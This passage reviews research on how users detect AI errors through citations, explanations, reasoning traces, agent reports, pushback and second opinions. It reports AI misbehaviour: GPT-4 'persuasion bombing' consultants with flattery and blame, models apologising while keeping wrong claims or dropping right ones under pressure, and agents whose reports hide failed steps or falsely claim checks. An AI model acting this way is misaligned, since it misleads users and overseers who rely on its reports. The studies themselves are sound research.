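Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence is weak. In their main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

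The 0.27-point penalty is also puzzling, because people looked at so few of the addresses. They couldn't have marked down links as irrelevant without seeing them, so much of the penalty may reflect chance differences between the groups. Even if it does, the experiment is a warning, because most participants had no way of knowing whether their citations were good.

People who looked at a citation's address trusted the answer less on average, but this may be because people who already had doubts were more likely to look. Having more citations seemed to encourage people to look. Of those who saw five per answer, 58% looked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. However, they may have read only the address, not the cited page, because moving the mouse over a citation counted as a check.

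### Does opening the sources help?

A second experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), measured whether sources help people reject wrong answers. Some of the researchers also worked on *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer, presented as coming from a fictional AI system, that was wrong half the time. Half of the answers had three links to real, relevant pages. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

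Some answers also included an explanation. For those without one, adding links reduced the share of people who accepted a wrong answer from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised the share who accepted a right answer from 67.2% to 73.4%. The links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas a general warning would at most have made them more suspicious of both.

The following table combines answers with and without explanations. Its last column counts rejecting the AI's answer as a flag.

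| Sources | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 72.7% | 19.5% | −0.3 |
| Shown | 76.6% | 27.4% | 0.1 |
| Shown but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% | 0.0 |
| Shown and opened | 81.7% | 37.0% | 0.6 |

Without sources, d' was negative, meaning that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. The links raised d' by about 0.4, which is a real improvement, but people still accepted nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers.

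The first two rows are a fair test because the researchers randomly chose which answers had links. The last two are less reliable because participants chose whether to open the links. People who open links may be more careful in general, or may already suspect a mistake. People opened the links for a quarter of the wrong answers, so if links helped only when opened, the overall gain of 8 points would mean that opening them added about 32 correct answers per 100 of those cases. The 13-point gap in the table could therefore exaggerate or understate the benefit.

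Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and overall, participants opened one for 26% of the answers that had one. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher, and they opened a source for 64% of such answers. People probably check more when someone is watching. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

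Links also made people more confident when the AI was wrong. When its wrong answers came without explanations, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask the AI a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. Many people still accepted the wrong answer, and links they didn't open may have kept them from asking a question that could have exposed the error.

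### Which citations are worth having?

When the AI gave a wrong answer, people still got 63% of the questions wrong even if they opened the links. One reason may be that the links led to whole pages, where the needed fact can be hard to find even if the page is accurate and relevant. Kim and colleagues picked three links at random from the five to ten that Perplexity had supplied for each question. On average, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. A link that opened at the right sentence might take a few seconds to check instead of a minute, and earlier calculations suggest that a quicker check is worth making more often. Neither this experiment nor Ding and colleagues' compared the two kinds of link, so how much people would gain is still untested.

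The cited passages must also reliably support correct claims. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are wrong, and the cited passages fail to support 9 of those 10. If the passages support 95% of the correct claims, a user who opens every link will find about 14 claims without support, and 9 of them will be wrong. If the passages support only 75% of the correct claims, she will find about 32 without support, and still only 9 will be wrong. She would have to investigate more than twice as many claims to find the same errors, and she might reasonably start ignoring citations that don't match.

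A cited source needs to be suitable for the claim as well as support it. In the EBU and BBC audit, Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without mentioning it was satire. A reader who skimmed the column could have found the claim there and felt reassured. For a tax deadline, the tax office's page is a much better source than a forum post that repeats the model's mistake.

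*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that deep-research tools should link every key claim to specific evidence, make contradictions visible and keep the effort of verification low. In the café owner's answer, a link next to "60 days" would open at the line on objections to tax assessments. That line gives the correct limit of 30 days, so she could notice the model's mistake before relying on it.

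## Do explanations and work reports reveal errors or cover them?

Most models explain their answers, and an explanation can expose a mistake. If the café owner reads that 60 days is the limit for taking a case to the tax court, she can see that the model gave the deadline for the wrong procedure. If the explanation is instead that the law allows plenty of time because objections take time to prepare, she has nothing to check, and the wrong deadline may seem more credible.

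### Highlighted words and a path through a maze

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from a US law school admission test. Some worked alone. The rest saw the answer and confidence of an AI system about as accurate as they were, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

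On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw its highlighted words got 88%. Explanations did not reliably change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. They tended to help when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews they raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5 points, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

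It is hard to check an AI's answer using the words it highlights as evidence. Suppose the AI calls a mixed review positive and highlights its most enthusiastic sentence. A reader can confirm that the sentence is enthusiastic, but she still has to read the rest to know whether the review is positive. The highlight may also encourage her to stop reading early. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues tried also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't reliably improve.

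Two members of that team later proposed a reason for such results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their example is a maze. If an AI claims there is a way through and draws the path, a person can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, but it shows that the person shouldn't rely on the AI's answer.

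Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did not in any of the 21 cases where the explanation didn't allow verification. In the other three, people did better with the AI, but seeing its answer and confidence was enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld were classifying experiments that had already been published and decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification.

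### When the explanation defends a wrong answer

Some answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment on links also came with a paragraph of explanation. The researchers generated these explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For answers without links, adding an explanation raised the share of people who accepted a right answer from 67.2% to 78.2%, and the share who accepted a wrong one from 78.2% to 82.8%. For answers with links, the share rose from 73.4% to 79.9% for right answers and from 68.2% to 76.9% for wrong ones.

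If we count rejecting an answer as flagging an error, explanations raised people's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (d') by about 0.2 when the answers had no links, and lowered it very slightly when they did. Mainly, though, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers without links, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65% to 28%, a larger drop than links alone produced.

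Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so those questions may have been easier in other ways.

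In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) created wrong responses by taking a model's step-by-step analyses of reasoning questions and changing the conclusion but not the steps, so that the two contradicted each other. They asked 24 people, most of whom regularly analysed information or made decisions at work, whether each response was correct. The researchers estimate that people caught 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. There were only seven wrong responses, two or three of each length, so the differences between lengths may come from the questions, and the longest response was only 150 words. Even at medium length, people missed about half of the errors, although they could have found them by comparing the conclusion with the steps above it.

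### Explaining the verdict or the doubt

A model could also explain why it is unsure. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that people could open on the same screen. The verdict was wrong half the time. People then chose whether to use it or do more research.

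One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of its certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty percentage. For example, one claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, which the AI judged false with 31% certainty. The first group read a quotation from the evidence, "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less". The second read a list of phrases that had raised or lowered the AI's certainty.

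| Explanation | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 1.0 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.0 |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.0 |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, and sensitivity was the same in all three. Explaining the AI's doubts may have made people slightly warier, but it didn't help them pick out the wrong verdicts. Some participants also found these explanations confusing.

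People who were given an explanation read less. Only 55–57% of them opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% of people without one. Those with an explanation still did about as well, perhaps because the explanations drew on specific passages of the evidence. Reading less would be safe only if those passages were representative, and Warren, Shklovski and colleagues warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive.

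People opened evidence far more often in this study than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The documents were a click away on the same screen, rather than on another website. The task also gave people little else to do. In early trials, some people concentrated so hard on the evidence that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

### Reading a model's reasoning

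Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users may see this text, called a reasoning trace, or a summary of it. Earlier research has found that the trace may leave out what determined the answer, even though it can look like a record of how the model got there.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

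| Shown with the answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against. They accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Those arguments did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a gap of 7 points could easily be chance.

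People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards to defend the answer. They rated the full trace helpful only 57% of the time. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged 56% of the answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 67% when they didn't. A trace that makes no sense to the reader may therefore be a useful warning.

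In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people checked solutions to problems with about four steps each. The researchers planted a mistake in some of the solutions and asked participants to find the faulty step, if there was one. When the solution was a plain series of steps, people found 95.5% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct solutions. When it began with a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% and wrongly flagged 19.2%. Yet when participants chose their favorite of six formats, the plan-first format got the most votes, with 26%.

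Each person saw only one solution in each format during this task, so the percentages are rough. The difference in false alarms is about three judgements, though the difference in mistakes found is harder to attribute to chance. Participants also knew they were looking for a mistake, unlike most users.

Fok and Weld's argument would explain why written reasoning helped more here than in the exam problems. Someone who can do the arithmetic can find the wrong line, but without understanding the chemistry, a reader can judge only whether the explanation sounds competent. Separating the reasoning into steps may also make mistakes easier to correct. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), participants who found an error gave feedback at the step where they noticed it.

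### When another AI checks the work

Some organizations have a second model check the first one's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how five such AI overseers responded to an account of how the work was done. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's criteria or failed one. The overseer received the recommendation alone or with a shorter or longer account of the assistant's steps. It could always see the customer review that exposed any mistake.

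The overseers caught about 99% of the bad recommendations without an account and 100% with a detailed one. But when the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, the overseers wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations without an account and 60% with a detailed one. In about 60% of the false alarms with unlabelled reviews, the overseer said it rejected the recommendation because nothing linked the reviews to the restaurants. Adding labels removed that complaint and reduced false alarms, but three of the five models still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. The rejection rates of the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less.

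Explanations made people in Kim and colleagues' experiment more willing to accept an answer, whereas detailed accounts made some of these models more willing to reject one. The comparison is loose because no people did the restaurant tasks. In both cases, though, the extra text changed the checkers' willingness to object more than their ability to recognize mistakes.

The extra caution could mostly add false alarms. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, adding a detailed account to unlabelled reviews would help the overseers catch one or two more errors per 1,000 recommendations, but it would also add about 190 false alarms. If a person had to review each flag, the automatic check would create a lot of the work it was supposed to save.

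Some of the accounts contained a false claim. According to one, the assistant had re-examined the budget evidence for a restaurant where a customer complained about an $80 meal for two. The overseers still caught such mistakes because they had the review. Someone with only the account would have had no way to check the claim.

### Reports from agents

Users of AI agents are often in that position. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or file system to do a job, sometimes over hundreds of steps, and its user usually reads a report at the end. If the café owner asks an agent to add up her costs for the year and one month's file won't open, the agent may total the other eleven months and report the result without mentioning the gap. Nothing prompts her to check, as with the events that the computer failed to announce in Skitka's experiment.

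A report can also overstate how much the agent checked. If the agent reports that it went through every invoice but it looked only at the largest ones, she has even less reason to look at the rest herself.

To catch such errors, the reader needs to know what the agent tried, what failed, what it assumed and what it didn't test. Suppose the café owner's agent has recalculated her profit and drafted the objection:

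| Part of the report | Example | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent tried | It added up every invoice in one folder | Remember that some invoices are in another folder |
| What failed | The file for June would not open, so the total leaves it out | Send a working copy |
| What it assumed | It counted the new oven as a cost for this year only | Ask her bookkeeper whether to spread the cost over several years |
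| What it did not test | It did not compare the total with her bank statements | Compare them before she sends the objection |

The entries have to be specific. If the agent gives the two totals it compared, she can repeat the check, but "I checked the figures" is no more use to her than the false claim about the restaurant's budget. A general note that some files may be missing would help as little as the general warnings under chatbots. None of the experiments above compared agents' reports with and without these four parts, so it is unknown how many more errors people would catch with them.

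Suppose a job took 40 steps, one of which contains a mistake, and the café owner has time to check ten. If she picks them at random, she has a 25% chance of finding the mistake. Now suppose the report lists eight steps that failed, rested on an assumption or went untested, and that such lists include the mistake 70% of the time. If she checks those eight and then two others, her chance rises to about 72%.

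The list helps her as long as it includes the faulty step more than 20% of the time, which is how often eight randomly chosen steps would include it. But when the agent leaves the faulty step off the list, she has only two minutes to check the other 32 steps, and her chance of finding the mistake falls to about 6%.

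## What happens when a user challenges an answer or wants a second opinion?

If the café owner suspects a mistake, her quickest option is to tell the model. But if it wrongly told her 60 days, it may defend the mistake until she gives up. It may also abandon a correct answer of 30 days if she objects because a friend once had 60.

A more stubborn model is harder to correct when it is wrong, but a model that gives way too easily will also accept mistaken corrections. The café owner needs a model that responds to her evidence, such as the line on the tax office's page, regardless of how firmly she objects.

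### Arguing with GPT-4

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first repeated it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of tactics. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

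The researchers sorted GPT-4's persuasive tactics into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. To seem credible, GPT-4 set out its calculations at length, described its errors as minor or blamed the consultant, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Its logical appeals used comparisons and precise-looking figures to support its original conclusion. To appeal to emotion, it told consultants "You are correct in your assessment" and used "we" to present the work as shared.

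Some of these replies may have been reasonable. A consultant who asks for a justification presumably wants figures, and perhaps the consultant in the example really hadn't provided any financial data. Downes, who writes about online learning, doubts that the task had a correct answer and says he might defend his approach if he were a business student. If there was no correct answer, the study can't show how often GPT-4 was defending a mistake.

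The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether questioning GPT-4 led to worse recommendations than accepting its first answer or checking it elsewhere. Longer arguments give a model more chances to use each tactic, whether or not it is trying harder to persuade. The researchers tested only one task and one model, which dates from 2023.

The first tactic is probably the most worrying in newer models. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the team's own article, warns that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and persuade them to override their expert judgement. If a reply adds ten supporting figures that each take two minutes to check, the user has 20 more minutes of checking to do.

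Large amounts of information also seem to be what makes models persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. These systems were trying to persuade people, so the results don't show how a newer model responds when a user queries a fact. But they suggest that users will find it hard to resist a model that defends a mistake.

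### Apologizing without changing the answer

A much larger study, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how 14 models respond to objections. The researchers used 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After each model answered, a script challenged it in one of six ways:

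- The claim is false.
- The claim has no evidence behind it.
- The model's reasoning or knowledge is poor.
- The claim contradicts established knowledge.
- The model has no right to give advice on the subject.
- The advice could cause harm.

Each type of challenge came in a mild, medium and strong version, and the researchers used only the types that suited the question. None of the challenges included evidence. A strong one might be just "That's completely false." Another language model labelled the 32,340 resulting replies.

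The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. But they apologized, praised the user or expressed some form of agreement in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2%. When a user objected that the Berlin Wall hadn't fallen in 1989, one model replied "You are right!", then repeated that it fell in 1989 and apologized for the error.

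About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology. The claim stayed unchanged in 59% of those replies, compared with 68% of the replies without an apology. That means models apologized in about 39% of the replies that changed the claim and 30% of those that didn't, so an apology is very weak evidence that the model has corrected anything. Models apologized in 23% of replies to mild challenges and 42% of replies to strong ones, without a corresponding rise in changed claims.

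A user could easily misread a reply that apologizes but repeats the same answer. Suppose the café owner objects to the 60 days, and the model says she is right to question it, apologizes for the confusion and explains that the period runs for 60 days from the date on the notice. She may stop reading after the apology and think the model has accepted her correction, or read on and conclude that it has reconsidered the figure and confirmed it.

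Most of the claims were probably right, so the 65% figure doesn't measure stubbornness. Alnasser and colleagues had two other models check the first answers to the fact questions, and about 96% were correct. Keeping the answer was usually the right response, especially to a challenge without evidence. The study provides little evidence about how models defend mistakes, since only about 40 of the 980 first answers to fact questions were wrong. The explanations and advice had no single correct answer to check against.

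The labels are also imprecise. In a sample of 320 replies, the labelling model agreed with a person about what had happened to the claim 71% of the time. In a smaller sample, two people agreed 69% of the time. Much of the disagreement was about whether a model had kept its claim or softened it.

Models varied widely in how often they dropped a claim when challenged. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because an equally small Qwen model dropped its claim in only 1.8%. When the user said a fact was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than usual, while the small DeepSeek model did so 25 points less often. When the user said the advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim about 25 points less often than usual. It rarely dropped a claim altogether, so it probably softened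 its advice.

When users complained that an answer had no evidence, models repeated the same facts 5 points more often than average and the same advice 9 points more often. Across all the challenges, 56% of replies gave some reasoning, but only 12% supported their position with a named source, such as a public health agency. The models in this test couldn't search the web, which limited the sources they could offer. Users who want a source they can check will probably do better to ask for a link, since saying that an answer is baseless mostly brings more argument.

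### Dropping a right answer

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure capitulation. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two very small models trivia questions and then pushed back in one of four ways. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 13% and 14% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because there are many wrong answers to switch to and only one right one.

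The most damaging kind of pushback differed between the two models. The Qwen model abandoned 50% of its right answers when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and 38% when the user said the answer was upsetting. For the Llama model, the figures were 38% and 52%. A developer who tested only one kind of objection could misjudge how firm a model is.

Larger models also change their answers when users challenge them. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of their verdicts. When the user instead claimed the opposite of the model's verdict, the models switched from right to wrong on 19.4% of the reviews and from wrong to right on 6.1%. Those changes should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points,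 but the paper reports a fall of 6.3, so the exact rates are doubtful.

The models in both studies are old or small, but some current models also change their answers easily when challenged. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on questions about geometry and physics in computer-generated images. A program drew each image and worked out the answers, so the researchers knew which answers were right. They then challenged the models' answers without giving evidence. Models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again, so the researchers also asked again without a challenge and adjusted for those changes.

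When challenged, models abandoned a larger share of their right answers. The increase was 6 percentage points for the firmest model and 73 for the least firm. Accuracy varied much less, from 41% to 69%, so it is a poor guide to whether a model will stand by a right answer.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to abandon a right answer, but also the least likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Grok 4.6 kept its right answers almost as often and corrected substantially more of its wrong ones. Holding firm and accepting correction are therefore separate abilities. Because the challenges contained no evidence, the test of correction shows only whether a model finds its own mistake when someone objects. It doesn't show whether the model would accept the tax office's page, which is what the café owner needs to know.

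Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which models were too confident in their first answers but overreacted when someone contradicted them, so the same model could seem stubborn in one exchange and compliant in the next.

### Why one flip rate misleads

Some studies report only a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a challenge. Suppose four models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, and a user then challenges every answer. For simplicity, assume that whenever a model changes a wrong answer, its new answer is right.

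| Model | Right answers dropped (of 80) | Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | Flip rate | Right answers afterwards (of 100) | Unchanged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80 | 80% |
| Changes a fifth of its answers at random | 16 | 4 | 20% | 68 | 80% |
| Changes mostly wrong answers | 2 | 18 | 20% | 96 | 98% |
| Changes mostly right answers | 18 | 2 | 20% | 64 | 78% |

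The last three models have the same flip rate, but one ends up with 96 right answers and another with 64. Training all of them to flip less would improve the last model but make the third worse. Jawaid and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two kinds of change separately.

The final column shows when it is worth asking "Are you sure?" If the third model keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is right rises from 80% to 98%. If the first or second model does so, the chance stays at 80%, because those models are just as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one. If the fourth model does so, the chance falls slightly. An ordinary user can't tell which of these models she is using, so a model's reply to a bare challenge shouldn't settle anything important.

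### Do models discourage second opinions?

Instead of arguing, the café owner could ask her bookkeeper or call the tax office. A model that told her there was no need would steer her away from people who could catch its mistake. There is very little direct evidence on how often models do this. The studies of challenges measured whether models changed their answers, and none counted remarks discouraging users from asking someone else.

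The closest evidence suggests that models often refer users elsewhere, at least after a user has objected. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, 28% of the replies about advice deferred to an outside authority, usually by recommending a professional. The rate was 57% for health advice, 49% for legal advice and 33% for financial advice, but only 6% for questions about facts and 3% for explanations. Referrals were most common where there is an obvious professional to see, and less common in politics and religion, where a bad answer may matter just as much.

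These referrals came after a challenge, so they don't show how often a model suggests a second opinion to someone who hasn't questioned it. Users with no doubts need that suggestion most. The café owner's first question was about a fact, so the model might not refer her to anyone even if she objected.

A model can also use a referral to avoid the question. In one example, a user with frequent migraines asked about painkillers, and the model suggested some common ones. When the user objected, the model apologized, said it wasn't authorized to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare professional. Seeing a doctor about frequent migraines is sensible, but the user still didn't know whether the original suggestion was wrong. The model could have been more helpful by saying which part of the advice was doubtful and what to ask the doctor.

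A model could also discourage second opinions indirectly, by making the user feel that she doesn't need one. If it tells her that her plan is excellent, for example, she has little reason to show it to anyone else. Researchers call a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. It includes giving in when a user objects and avoiding challenges to her assumptions or self-image. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it agreed too readily. Jittham recounts that users said it endorsed obviously false claims and reinforced worrying beliefs.

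People may also come to trust a model more while it is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard arguments against it.

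*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment with 199 people in which those who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send further messages to the chatbot in the experiment and less likely to consult websites or other AI tools. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so people's experiences during the task may have influenced it. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a persuasive or flattering model reduces second opinions without advising against them. Nobody has shown this directly. Doing so would require following the same users long enough to see whether they stop asking other people.

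### Do second opinions help?

The same experiment tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can easily look elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues asked each participant six multiple-choice questions and showed a chatbot's answer with each one, which was wrong half the time. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

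People accepted many wrong answers even though checking was easy. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Participants who consulted more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, tended to answer more questions correctly. The number of ordinary websites they opened made no difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to searching the web.

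The evidence for that advice is weak, for two reasons. First, people who generally consulted more AI sources did better, but a given person did no better on questions where they consulted more than usual. People who compare several AI tools may simply be more careful or better informed. Second, consulting AI sources was linked to higher accuracy only when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, neither AI sources nor websites were reliably linked to accuracy, so second opinions may have reassured people about right answers without helping them find the wrong ones.

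Web searches may have failed partly because people stopped too soon. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and they had already seen the chatbot's answer. Yazan and colleagues think this answer anchored them, so they searched for a match and accepted a single one as enough. Matches were easy to find because the researchers had picked wrong answers that commonly appear in search results. Searching would probably work better for a tax deadline, which has an official page.

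People who said they were familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. People who reported knowing more about AI and chatbots were better at rejecting wrong answers, although they didn't check more often. Perhaps they were better at judging what they found when they did check.

A second opinion that contradicts the first can be very effective if it reaches the user. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, later corrections reversed the effect of the model's arguments for a conspiracy theory. But the researchers supplied those corrections, whereas the café owner would have to decide to look for a second opinion. Randazzo and colleagues recommend that organizations train staff to check facts outside the chat and run a separate model that criticizes the first one's answers, so that checking doesn't depend on someone becoming suspicious.

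Models can benefit from second opinions too. Jawaid and colleagues showed each model other models' answers to the same question, then asked it to answer again. All ten models corrected some of their mistakes, with gains of 9 to 35 points. Five showed no clear increase in how often they abandoned right answers, and only one showed an increase of more than ten points. Real answers from other models therefore tended to help more than a user's unsupported objection, probably because they contained some information about the right answer.

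When the researchers made up identical answers from three other models, all ten models abandoned more right answers than they did when shown real answers. Unanimous agreement is persuasive, but how much it should count depends on whether the sources reached their answers independently.

### When two models make the same mistake

Asking a second model helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Models from different developers can learn from much of the same text and find the same pages when they search. They can therefore make the same errors, as Yazan and colleagues' questions illustrate. In 2001, bottlenose dolphins became the first animals other than primates to recognize themselves in a mirror. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and several sources wrongly describe it as the first. A chatbot that relies on those sources will name the elephants, and an AI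 search summary or a person who looks it up may do the same.

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. When they both get a question wrong, assume they give the same wrong answer.

| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | Questions on which they disagree | First model's errors exposed (of 100) | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
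| 10% (errors are independent) | 180 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 140 | 70 | 3.5% |
| 60% | 80 | 40 | 6.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 10% |

A disagreement is useful in any of the first three rows. The two models are equally accurate, so when they disagree, the first one is wrong half the time, compared with 10% of the time overall. If a second model tells the café owner that she has 30 days, she should stop and check the notice, even if the two models share most of their errors.

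Agreement is much harder to interpret. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, the chance falls only to 6.5%. The user can't easily tell which case she is in. Asking a third model won't help much if it relies on the same page, because all three matching answers would then rest on a single source.

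Asking the same model again is closer to the last row, as Shatz's three searches showed. A person can also share a model's mistake. Her bookkeeper, for example, might look up the deadline by asking a chatbot. The notice and the tax office are better sources because they don't depend on what any model has read.

If the café owner tells a second model that she has 60 days to object and asks whether that's right, she is making the kind of unsupported assertion that led some models in Jawaid and colleagues' study to abandon most of their right answers. She is more likely to get an independent answer if she asks how long she has without mentioning the 60 days.

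## Does using a model weaken the ability to catch its errors later?

The café owner's best independent check on a model is her own reading of the notice. If she asks a model about every notice, she may get better dates for years while becoming worse at reading notices herself, and only a test without the model would show the decline. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students ChatGPT for maths practice. The students' practice results improved by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than a control group in an exam without ChatGPT.

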